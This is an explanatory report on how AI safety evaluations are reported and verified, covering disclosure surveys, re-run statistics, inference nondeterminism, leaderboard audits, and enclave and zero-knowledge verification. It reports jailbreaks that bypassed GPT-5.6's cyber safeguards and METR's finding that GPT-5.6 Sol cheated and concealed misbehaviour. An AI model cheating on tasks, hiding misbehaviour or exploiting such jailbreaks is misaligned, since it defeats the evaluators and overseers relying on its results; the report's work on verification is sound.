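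In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report results both with and without safeguards. They found that OpenAI had done so for o1, while Anthropic had reported only on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that refused less, and Google only on Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. They then tested four models themselves. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to avoid refusals, and measured compliance by rewriting those questions as openly dangerous requests.

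| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

On the knowledge test alone, GPT-4o and o1 would have looked equally risky, and on the compliance test alone, o1 would have looked as risky as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced all four models, but Bowen and colleagues' argument applies just as well to newer ones. They present the exercise as an illustration, with arbitrary thresholds for risk.

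The GPT-5.6 system card contains a result of the kind they wanted. OpenAI's automated search found a jailbreak that worked on many different requests, and OpenAI tested it on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it scored without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after further fixes. The 83.0% shows what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed. The 0% applies only to that attack, and AISI went on to find others.

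### What surveys of published reports found

*Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between October 2023 and February 2025. Each report got 0 (nothing), 1 (minimal) or 2 (comprehensive) on nine items, and the average score was 0.86. Limitations scored highest, with an average of 1.30. Eighteen reports mentioned them, but only eight did so thoroughly, and most didn't connect them to particular choices of method. Seven reports gave the evaluators' resources and level of access. Three covered how the evaluators were chosen, their contracts or conflicts of interest, and even these mostly described the people hired to provide human scores for comparison. None stated when its results would go out of date.

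*Audit Cards* also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies, and found that only two required or recommended disclosing the evaluators' access and resources. Its three-point scores are crude, and the people who assigned them were promoting their own template, but the finding that no reports had an expiry condition depends little on fine judgement.

Chemical and biological tests have a more detailed standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developed in consultation with 23 experts, lists what a reader needs to interpret such a test, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with this checklist. Of its 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were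 fully met by at least one. No report even partly met the other seven, which included giving an example question and describing the elicitation in full. Individual tests met fewer criteria than these combined totals.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met, best single test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 applicable |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

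Some omissions changed what readers would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but it had used a version with one correct option per question. When the test's makers required models to pick every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The makers published their recommendation to use this stricter format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI can hardly be blamed for not following it, but listing the easier format as a known gap would have warned readers. Google's report gave no human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although one of the human scores came from a harder version.

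The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so reporting across the industry was probably worse. They also came out before the standard, and Reed and colleagues, who helped write it, thought that reporting was improving. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card somewhat supports that view. OpenAI discloses that AISI found jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours, and expects to find more. It also reports a small decline from GPT-5.5 on the most severe biology requests, where the share of replies that were not unsafe fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. One company's card cannot show a trend, but OpenAI could have left out both of these unwelcome results.

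Government advice has also become more specific. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada issued guidance that the Canadian AI Safety Institute dates to July 2026. The department asks evaluators to state at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. It warns that a model used to count refusals may make systematic mistakes, and asks evaluators to disclose how far people checked the model's counts, as the developer does in its second entry. It doesn't ask for the likely direction of a bias or for a closing date, so a developer could follow the guidance and omit both.

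### Would a list of gaps help attackers?

A broad description of a gap is usually much more useful to a customer deciding whether to rely on the model than to an attacker. It does give attackers some help, because one who reads that nobody tested repeated requests will know what to try first. But an attacker could try repeated requests anyway, in an afternoon. AISI needed only hours to break safeguards that OpenAI had worked on for months, though it had inside information that ordinary attackers lack.

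Openness has exceptions, such as working attack instructions and questions about making weapons. Under the Canadian guidance, openness is the default, but evaluators should withhold dangerous test material, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test questions that developers might train on. Evaluators can instead publish how they built and checked the test, with invented examples. OpenAI similarly withheld the attack on GPT-5.5 but disclosed that AISI had not verified the model's final safeguards.

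The developer can also release information in stages. When it publishes the scorecard, it also publishes the kind of gap and its likely effect, and gives the full details to a government institute. Once it has fixed the gap, or on a date set in advance if it has not, it publishes as much of the rest as is safe. Without that date, a developer could keep a gap secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

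When details must stay secret, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the report. OpenAI has done the first part. It wrote four scenarios of novel biological threats, withheld them from the GPT-5.6 card as too dangerous to publish, and shared them with what it calls "select trusted third parties". Readers would have more evidence if OpenAI had named those parties beside the disclosure and printed their conclusions.

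The third party must also be free to publish an unfavourable statement. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but it asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In its statement, a reviewer should therefore name the files it read and disclose whether the developer could have blocked publication.

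### Liability, candour and boilerplate

If a model harms someone in August by giving in to repeated requests, a June scorecard admitting that nobody had tested such requests could help that person sue the developer. Withholding the entry protects the developer only partly, because courts can often order a company to hand over internal documents that record the same gap. A dated entry with a plan to close the gap may also help to show that the developer took care, although missing the planned date would suggest that it didn't. Hiding a problem has risks too. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Even so, a cautious lawyer will often advise a developer to write as little as possible. Lawmakers could change that advice by giving honest entries some legal protection, but that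 might weaken the claims of people who were harmed.

Candid developers may also lose customers to rivals that list no gaps, which is part of why weak results go unpublished. Expert readers don't always hold disclosed faults against a developer. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI shared further internal incidents. METR took this as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to detect worse problems, and wrote that a model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more. Most buyers will not reason this way. A common reporting form would help them, because a blank gaps section would stand out. Scoring rules can help too. Under *Audit Cards*, a report with no outside review could still get full marks for that item if it openly said so and justified it. Developers might learn to admit small faults in order to look honest, so readers should check whether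 the listed gaps affect the main claims.

The practice is most likely to fail through boilerplate, because developers reuse text from one report to the next. In the 23 April 2026 version of the GPT-5.5 system card, the section on AI self-improvement concludes that GPT-5.4 Thinking did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability. The charts below that sentence cover GPT-5.5, so it was probably left over from an earlier card. The six fields make copying harder, because a bias estimate or closing date from an old scorecard will usually look wrong in a new one. They also take time to fill in, and *Audit Cards* concedes that fuller reporting may burden small evaluators and rushed evaluations. A developer short of time should start with the gaps that could reverse a conclusion, such as the doubtful grading in the example. It should also carry unfinished entries over to the next scorecard with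 their original dates, so that readers can count how many it closed on time.

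## Re-running a published evaluation

A reader who doubts the developer's 82% can check it in four stages. It makes sense to start with the easiest, because a fault there can make the harder ones pointless. For example, if the file of 500 replies is not the one the developer signed, there is no reason to recount its refusals.

### The order of checks

| Check | What the reader needs | What a failure may mean |
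|---|---|---|
| Verify the signature and hashes | The signed record, its files and the developer's public key | Someone changed a file, or the reader has the wrong version or an incomplete download |
| Recompute the score from the stored outputs | The 500 replies and the scoring rule, plus the grading model if there is one | The developer miscounted, or used a different scoring rule from the one it published |
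| Run the same snapshot again | The weights, or an API that serves the same snapshot | Bad luck, different settings, a different snapshot, a lucky first score or an invented one |
| Vary the prompts or the harness | The same access and more computing | The score depends on the setup, so the developer's claim is too broad |

Only the last two checks need access to the model under test.

Readers who check hashes also need to know where the expected values came from. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a program that compares a model file's size and SHA-256 digest with a manifest and refuses to start the model if either differs. Fisa labels the result "integrity only" because a match does not establish who supplied the expected digest. Readers should therefore get the developer's public key from somewhere other than the page that hosts the scorecard.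 Someone could also replace the file after the check but before the software loads it.

A reader can recompute the score by applying the published scoring rule to the stored replies. If the reader counts 350 refusals where the developer counted 410, the difference comes from the scoring, since both used the same replies. A developer that invented all 500 replies would pass this check, and only a new run could expose the fabrication.

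Re-running an evaluation with the same settings can confirm the result but not how widely it applies. Suppose a published refusal rate of 82% falls to 60% when each request opens with a polite greeting. The 82% would still be correct for the original test, but customers could not rely on it.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Running the same snapshot again seldom produces the same 500 replies. The most familiar reason is sampling, in which the model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the software picks one at random. Evaluators can remove this randomness by fixing the random seed or setting the temperature to zero, but the replies may still differ.

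The rest of the variation starts with arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰. A computer returns 0 because it rounds 0.1 + 10²⁰ to 10²⁰, but it returns 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). The lab also took eight numbers that should add up to zero, shuffled and summed them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

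A language model adds up long lists of numbers to produce each token, and the order of addition can vary. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the main cause is changes in batch size. A server processes requests from many users together, and to save time its software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches. The reply to one of the 500 requests can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Another common theory is that the order varies because thousands of parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, but the lab shows that a graphics chip gives identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) repeats the lab's diagnosis.

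Gond, Kamath and colleagues (*LLM-42*, 2026) measured how far a small difference spreads. They sent 350 requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then with batching, and compared the 512-token replies. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some replies matched throughout. After the first different token, the two versions usually diverged immediately, because the model bases each new token on the earlier ones.

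Batching alone probably changes few scores in a plain refusal test, since a model usually shows in its first sentence whether it will refuse. Batching may matter more for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and for agents that take many steps.

Evaluators who use an API also have to cope with providers' changes. While building HAL, a public ranking of AI agents, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found that some providers swap the weights behind a model's name without notice (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other providers, could by default serve copies of a model stored at different precision under one name. OpenAI removed an option from its API for the models o3 and o4-mini, which broke several harnesses. When a developer retires a model whose weights are private, no outsider can repeat the test.

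If a language model grades the replies, its verdicts can vary for the same reasons. An evaluator can measure this variation by grading the same stored replies twice. Some agent tests also use a model to play the customer, and its responses may differ between runs.

### The price of an exact repeat

Software can remove the effect of batching by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. SGLang and vLLM, two popular programs for running models, both offer this, but it slows them down. Gond and colleagues measured 527 trillion operations a second for ordinary matrix multiplication on their chip and 194 trillion for the fixed-order version, a loss of 63%. In another test, a server handling 11 requests at once produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed an exactly repeatable reply, all 11 had to use the slower method, and output fell to about 415. *CoRun* (2026) found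 matrix multiplications that took up to 36.2 times as long.

Newer methods aim to reduce the overhead of exact repetition. Gond and colleagues' system generates tokens at full speed, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size and discards any that do not match. More than half of requests need no correction, and requests that don't need exact repetition skip the check. *CoRun* relies on most of the software giving a token the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch keeps the same shape.

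An evaluator with its own hardware can easily run 500 requests at half speed. It also needs the same type of chip and the same software versions as the developer, because results may differ on others, according to Thinking Machines Lab. An evaluator with only an API depends on the provider to offer an exact mode.

If an outsider runs the snapshot with the developer's seed and all 500 replies match the digests in the signed record, the snapshot almost certainly produced the original replies. However, an exact repeat gives readers no new information about the usual refusal rate. If the developer tried ten seeds and published the most favorable result, the repeat would produce that same result. An evaluator should therefore run the test once with the developer's seed and several times with new ones.

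### 410 refusals, then 395

Suppose an outside team runs the same 500 requests with a new seed and counts 395 refusals, or 79%. The gap is 3 points. A standard test compares it with the gap that chance would produce, using the average rate of 80.5%:

z = (0.82 − 0.79) / √(2 × 0.805 × 0.195 / 500) = 0.03 / 0.0251 ≈ 1.2.

If nothing had changed between the runs, a gap at least this large would occur about 23% of the time. The formula behind that figure assumes each team drew its own 500 requests from a large pool, but both teams used the same 500. With item-level records, the outside team can compare the runs request by request.

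| | Refused in the re-run | Not refused in the re-run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in the original run | 370 | 40 | 410 |
| Not refused in the original run | 25 | 65 | 90 |
| Total | 395 | 105 | 500 |

The result stayed the same for 435 requests. The other 65 changed, with 40 refusals lost and 25 gained. If the model's behaviour was the same in both runs, each change was as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, the usual method for paired results of this kind, gives

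z = (40 − 25) / √(40 + 25) = 15 / 8.06 ≈ 1.9.

Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time, or about 8% by an exact calculation with coin tosses.

The paired test suits a repeated set of requests because some requests are much harder to refuse than others. A team that drew new requests might get more of the hard ones by chance, and the formula for independent samples has to allow for this. When two teams use the same requests, chance has less effect on the gap between their results, so the standard error of the gap falls from 2.5 points to 1.6. A reader who has only the two totals cannot run the paired test.

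Neither result reaches 1.96, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, but this does not confirm the 82%. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 6 points, and the two scores fall on opposite sides of the registered 80% threshold. More runs would help, since z would rise to about 2.5 if ten re-runs averaged 395 refusals.

A much larger z would show that the refusal rate differed between the runs, but it would not prove dishonesty. The provider might have updated a filter, or the second team might have allowed shorter replies. The team should read the 40 replies that no longer count as refusals and look for a common cause. A small z would not rule out dishonesty either, because the developer could have run the evaluation several times and published the best result. With this amount of variation, one run's total typically lands about 6 refusals above or below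 the average. The best of five runs would be about 7 above it, and an outsider could hardly distinguish that from chance.

Item-level records offer some protection against invented results. If someone had made up the original scores without running the model, by spreading 410 refusals at random over the 500 requests, the two records would disagree on about 157 requests instead of 65. A more careful forger could reduce the disagreement by guessing which requests are hard or by running a similar model.

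### What Evaluation Cards counted

Few published results come with enough detail for such a comparison. In *Evaluation Cards*, a June 2026 survey of results on 635 benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with the settings needed for a minimal re-run. For ordinary benchmarks, these were the temperature and the maximum reply length. For tests of agents, they also included the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

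Of 50,461 entries, 96.5% lacked at least one of these fields, most often the maximum length (missing from 95.6%) or the temperature (93.9%). Every agent entry lacked both the plan and the limits. The survey did not cover the random seed or the hardware, so outsiders may be unable to repeat some of the remaining 3.5% exactly. The median benchmark had documentation for 10.7% of a broader list of 28 fields, which includes a benchmark's purpose and known limits.

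Developers disclosed fewer of these settings than outsiders even on the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, so the gap does not come from a difference in what they tested. Part of it may come from the format, because many results enter the collection as logs from evaluation software, which records settings automatically, unlike a developer's table in a blog post.

Few scores can be compared, because 98.2% of pairs had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported on the same metric in 181 groups, and their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of these (51.9%). But among all pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% exceeded the threshold. The threshold is also the same for every benchmark and does not account for chance. On a 50-question test, a difference of three questions is 6 points, which exceeds the threshold. A gap between 82%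 and 79% would not count as a divergence.

On 11 November 2026, Reuel and colleagues' live site listed 134,652 entries, 78% of which left at least one setup item undisclosed. The site put divergence between parties at 21%. The collection had more than doubled since June, so although these figures look better than June's, they do not show that anyone's reporting improved. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide on the same site, still puts the share of scores with complete setup documentation at about 3%. It tells readers to treat a blank as "not reported" rather than as a low score.

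### What open records have made possible

Reuel and colleagues could count missing settings only because others had already gathered the results in one format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes that collection, which by May 2026 held more than 200,000 results on 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The results had arrived in 31 formats. Converters translate the logs of three widely used evaluation programs. An optional second file holds each prompt, reply and score. If a contributor does not know a setting, the record marks it as missing instead of filling in a default.

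The project keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, it stores two scores for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark: 63.7 and 48.8. The scores differ because they came from different harnesses. Nobody may overwrite an accepted record, and contributors must publish corrections and retractions as separate entries.

HELM, a set of leaderboards from Stanford University, publishes every request it sends to a model and every reply, which helps readers check a ranking they have reason to doubt. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) describes a leaderboard that Stanford built with Arabic.AI, a company whose own model came first. Nothing suggests that the company influenced the scores, and anyone can recompute them from the published replies. Outsiders can also use the open-source software to re-run the evaluation on the best model with public weights, a version of Qwen3 that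 scored 0.786, but they would need access from Arabic.AI to re-run it on the winner.

### Errors that an outsider found in HAL

The best evidence for publishing outputs comes from an audit, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026). Liu ran no models and used only files that HAL and another agent benchmark, τ²-bench, had published.

HAL had compared two harnesses on TAU-bench Airline, a test in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, a general-purpose harness scored 13 points below one built for the benchmark. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose harness often closed conversations in a way that did not count. As a result, the grader had scored only 51% of that harness's conversations, against 98% for the other harness, and HAL had recorded the rest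 as failures. Without knowing this, readers would have concluded that general-purpose agents are much less accurate.

Liu applied the benchmark's own scoring rule to the ungraded conversations. The general-purpose harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared. Most of the gain came from lookup-only tasks, which the agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require changing the database, the score rose only from 28% to 33%.

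Liu found two more errors in HAL. In 70 of 134 runs, the reported cost was exactly double the true cost because the software had counted some calls to the model twice. In 68% of 2,334 records, the list of the agent's actions included actions the grader had taken while checking the answer, so a study of agent behavior based on these records would partly describe the grader's behavior. In 58 of these records, the agent had used no tools, but the list showed the complete correct sequence of actions.

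HAL's maintainers confirmed all three errors within five weeks and posted warnings on the site, but by 3 November 2026 they had not corrected the numbers. Liu's first report, in September, also contained an error, misclassifying 73 conversations as ungraded, and Liu later published a correction.

Signing HAL's files would not have prevented this, because the files were authentic but wrong. Liu suggests that every leaderboard state what share of attempts its grader scored. A reader who saw "30%, with 51% graded" would have known to doubt the score.

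The audit of τ²-bench shows that a recount can go wrong too. One software release changed the scoring criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 older conversations, 77 results changed, and models' scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points. On a set of telecom tasks, the newer software misread how four files had been recorded. It still printed a score for each file, but the scores were 59 to 82 points lower. A reader whose recomputed score differs from the published one should therefore first check that the scorer's digest matches the one in the manifest.

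### The cost of repeating agent tests

The refusal test is cheap to repeat. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most expensive models in HAL, cost $75 per million output tokens. At that price, 500 replies at the maximum length of 2,000 tokens would cost $75.

Agents cost much more to test, because one task can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts across 9 models and 9 benchmarks. Testing one model cost $13 on average on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. They didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Some of these figures may be too high because of the double counting. In the runs Liu checked, reported costs exceeded true costs by 36.5% overall.

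At these prices, ten repeats of an average Online Mind2Web run would cost about $4,500, and ten with Claude Opus 4.1 would cost about $200,000. Labour adds to the cost. Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week, and one run could last weeks if the tasks ran one after another. HAL cut both to hours, partly by using hundreds of virtual machines at once.

Outsiders with less money can first recompute the score, as Liu did in a few days, and then repeat a random sample of tasks. Repeating 50 of 500 tasks would take a tenth of the cost. If results vary as much as in the refusal example, they should expect 6 or 7 to change by chance if the original scores are genuine, and about 16 if the developer invented them. A sample of 50 is therefore large enough to raise suspicion of an invented record, but far too small to detect a drop of 3 points.

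### When test items reach the training data

Publishing every prompt and reply makes an evaluation easier to check but may spoil the test for later models. A model trained on the 500 requests may learn to refuse those specific requests, which would raise its score to 95% without much change in how it treats other harmful requests. An evaluator could detect this by writing 250 new requests of the same kind and comparing the two refusal rates. If the model refused 95% of the published requests and 80% of the new ones, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance.

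Publication does not affect a re-run of the original snapshot, because its weights were fixed before the requests appeared. The exception is an agent with web access, which can look up the answers during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases of agents doing this, on Hugging Face or in published papers. Test items can also leak through the harness. One harness in TAU-bench's official software included real test items among the examples it showed the agent. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this in their logs after paying for the runs, and excluded the results.

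HAL encrypts its published logs and puts the password in a public script. Anyone can open them, as Liu did, but programs that collect text for training probably will not. A developer could do the same with its 500 requests and replies, or publish them only when it retires the test. Some evaluators keep the test items secret permanently, so outsiders need other ways to check the score.

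## Verifying results when the model or the test is secret

An evaluator that wants to reuse its test can't publish the requests, and a developer that sells access to a model won't hand over the weights. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something the other wants to hide. Readers who see neither the model nor the test still want evidence that the model got the reported score.

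Developers and evaluators both have good reasons for secrecy. Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars, and a thief who took the weights could remove the model's refusals. An evaluator wants to keep its test prompts out of training data and, if they are dangerous, out of public view. A developer that knows exactly how an evaluator tests a product can also tune the product to the test. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and changed how their emission controls worked.

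Evaluators usually settle for the developer's API, which shows the developer every request in plain text. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep the requests, but outsiders can't check this. The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one. A developer could also use the API to give evaluators a more cautious snapshot of the model than it gives customers.

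### Attestable Audits, step by step

Suppose that an outside evaluator wrote the 500 requests in the example and keeps them secret. In the design that *Attestable Audits* proposes, the developer and the evaluator both load their secrets into one trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave. The chip holds a secret key, and its manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software that it loads and signs the hashes, so both sides can check what will happen to their files before they send them. The audit then runs as follows:

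1. The enclave generates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs a statement that links the public key to the software.
2. The developer checks the statement, encrypts the model for the enclave and uploads it.
3. The evaluator does the same with the 500 requests and the scoring code.
4. The enclave decrypts everything in protected memory, runs the test and outputs only the total, 410.
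5. The chip signs a statement that links the hash of the model and the hash of the test to the total. The enclave publishes it in a transparency log and shuts down.

Step 5 of the paper's pseudocode mistakenly omits the total from the signed data, which include the two hashes, although the text says the statement covers all three. Anyone who builds the system should follow the text, because otherwise someone could report a total of 440 alongside a genuine statement from a run that scored 410.

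A further stage lets customers check that they are getting the audited model. A second enclave downloads the audit's statement from the log, loads the developer's model and stops if the model's hash differs from that of the audited model. The customer encrypts a prompt for this enclave and receives the reply with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. A developer that swapped in a different snapshot after the audit could not produce this statement.

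All of this depends on trusting the hardware vendor, and researchers have broken enclaves before, for example by sending malicious interrupts or giving the processor false information about its memory. The two sides could run the audit on several vendors' chips, so that readers could rely on the vendor they trust. But the secrets would then be less safe, since breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak the weights and the test. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, adds that even a sound attestation shows only that the right model processed the right input, not that it made a good decision.

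### The prototype's price and scores

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics chip (GPU). To fit the model into memory, the researchers compressed it to 4 bits per weight. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and repeated the tests without an enclave and on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | Same cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
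|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By these prices the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that compares an ordinary processor ($2.61) with a GPU ($0.12) and leaves out the enclave. If all 500 replies in the example ran to the maximum of 2,000 tokens, the enclave would take more than six days and cost $58, while the GPU would take 83 minutes and cost $1.20. Most of the delay comes from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave slowed the processor by only a tenth. The enclave did double the price, because it needed a larger machine.

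The 51.4% score applies only to the compressed model. Part of the gap to 58.9% comes from badly formatted answers, since the compressed model got 57.4% of the readable ones right. The paper also gives a GPU score of 54.6%, which may count unreadable answers as wrong. If so, the two models differ by only two or three points when scored the same way.

The comparison is less informative about safety. The toxicity rates represent 12 and 13 replies out of 500, and only 1.78% of ToxicChat's prompts, or about nine in a sample of 500, try to get past a model's safeguards. Compression could therefore weaken refusals substantially without the comparison revealing it. In an optional stage of the design, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement that the small version came from the large one, but the statement does not establish that the two behave alike. The developer could run both versions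 on a public set of harmful requests and compare their replies to each request, or serve customers the compressed version that it tested.

### Double-blind evaluation on a GPU

Newer GPUs have enclaves of their own, which remove most of the slowdown. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. *Attestable Audits* had projected that the overhead could fall to as little as five times on a GPU.

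*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reports a test of this kind on a commercial model. Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on one Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, loaded prompts from the unused reserve of the AILuminate safety benchmark, covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own set of prompts. In a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute, the same technology had handled only GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, and five rows of test data.

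Both sides had to approve all code before the enclave would run it. Because code can contain trade secrets, either side could black out parts of it, and software would check that the hidden parts called only functions from an agreed list, none of which could send data out. Google could not fully meet this condition because rewriting the model's software to use only open components would have taken too much work. Some proprietary code therefore went into the enclave without inspection, which AVERI accepted.

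The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break it. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. Google's services signed and checked the attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can agree to work this way, but AVERI still had to trust Google a great deal. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google. The paper contains no scores and describes no step for checking that the weights in the enclave match the ones Google's customers use.

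Contracts and code review took more effort than the computing. Larger models would add a technical problem because they run on many linked machines. Trask and colleagues leave enclaves that span multiple machines to future work.

### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof replaces the trusted chip with mathematics. The type used here, a zkSNARK, is a short file which shows that a computation gave a stated result. Anyone can check it without repeating the computation or seeing its secret inputs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, first applied it to whole evaluations of many kinds of model. For each test input xᵢ, the developer publishes

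(xᵢ, yᵢ, πᵢ, H(W)),

where yᵢ is the model's output, H(W) is the hash of its weights W, and πᵢ is a proof that a model whose weights have this hash produces yᵢ from xᵢ. If every proof passes and the hash stays the same throughout, the reader can add up the score. The developer can also wrap the 500 proofs in one larger proof that reveals only the total, so that rivals can't train on the replies. That takes more computing, and in the refusal test the developer would also have to prove the verdicts of any model that did the grading.

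The weights stay hidden, although the proof reveals the model's general architecture. The developer still sees the test, because it has to run the model on every request. Bucknall and colleagues therefore class this as a proposal that protects only one side.

South and colleagues needed a separate proof for each token that a language model generated, which would mean up to a million proofs for 500 replies of 2,000 tokens. The language models they tested were small, such as a copy of GPT-2. To reduce the computation, they suggested answering customers immediately and generating proofs later, only on request. If a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies and a customer demanded proofs for 60 replies chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

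### Proofs for larger models

Several groups produced such proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters within months after Bicakci called this computationally prohibitive in April 2026.

The older tools are slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed one of them, DeepProve, on ordinary processors, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed another, zkLLM. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure for an earlier system, VerInf, on the same model. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a system for models of about 30 billion parameters.

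| System | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds for 16 tokens |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

The hardware differs, so the table shows only rough progress. Maverick is also easier than its size suggests, because it uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. The start-up Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second on another model. However, it has not published its code, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks alpha results.

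FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model. That is too much for any company to use it on every reply to customers, but an evaluation has far fewer replies. If an evaluation had 500 requests, and each request and its reply fitted into 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove them all in about 78 minutes. A reader would then download 9.4 gigabytes of proofs and check them in under two and a half hours on an ordinary 24-thread processor.

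The test in the example would have to change before FlashProve could be used on it, because FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens or random sampling, and the developer allowed replies of 2,000 tokens at a temperature of 0.7. Ticong adds in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's main benchmark checked only one token of each reply, though checking every token took no measurably longer. Solberg points out that the check on every token uses a looser standard, and that a reply cut short would still pass as a shorter reply.

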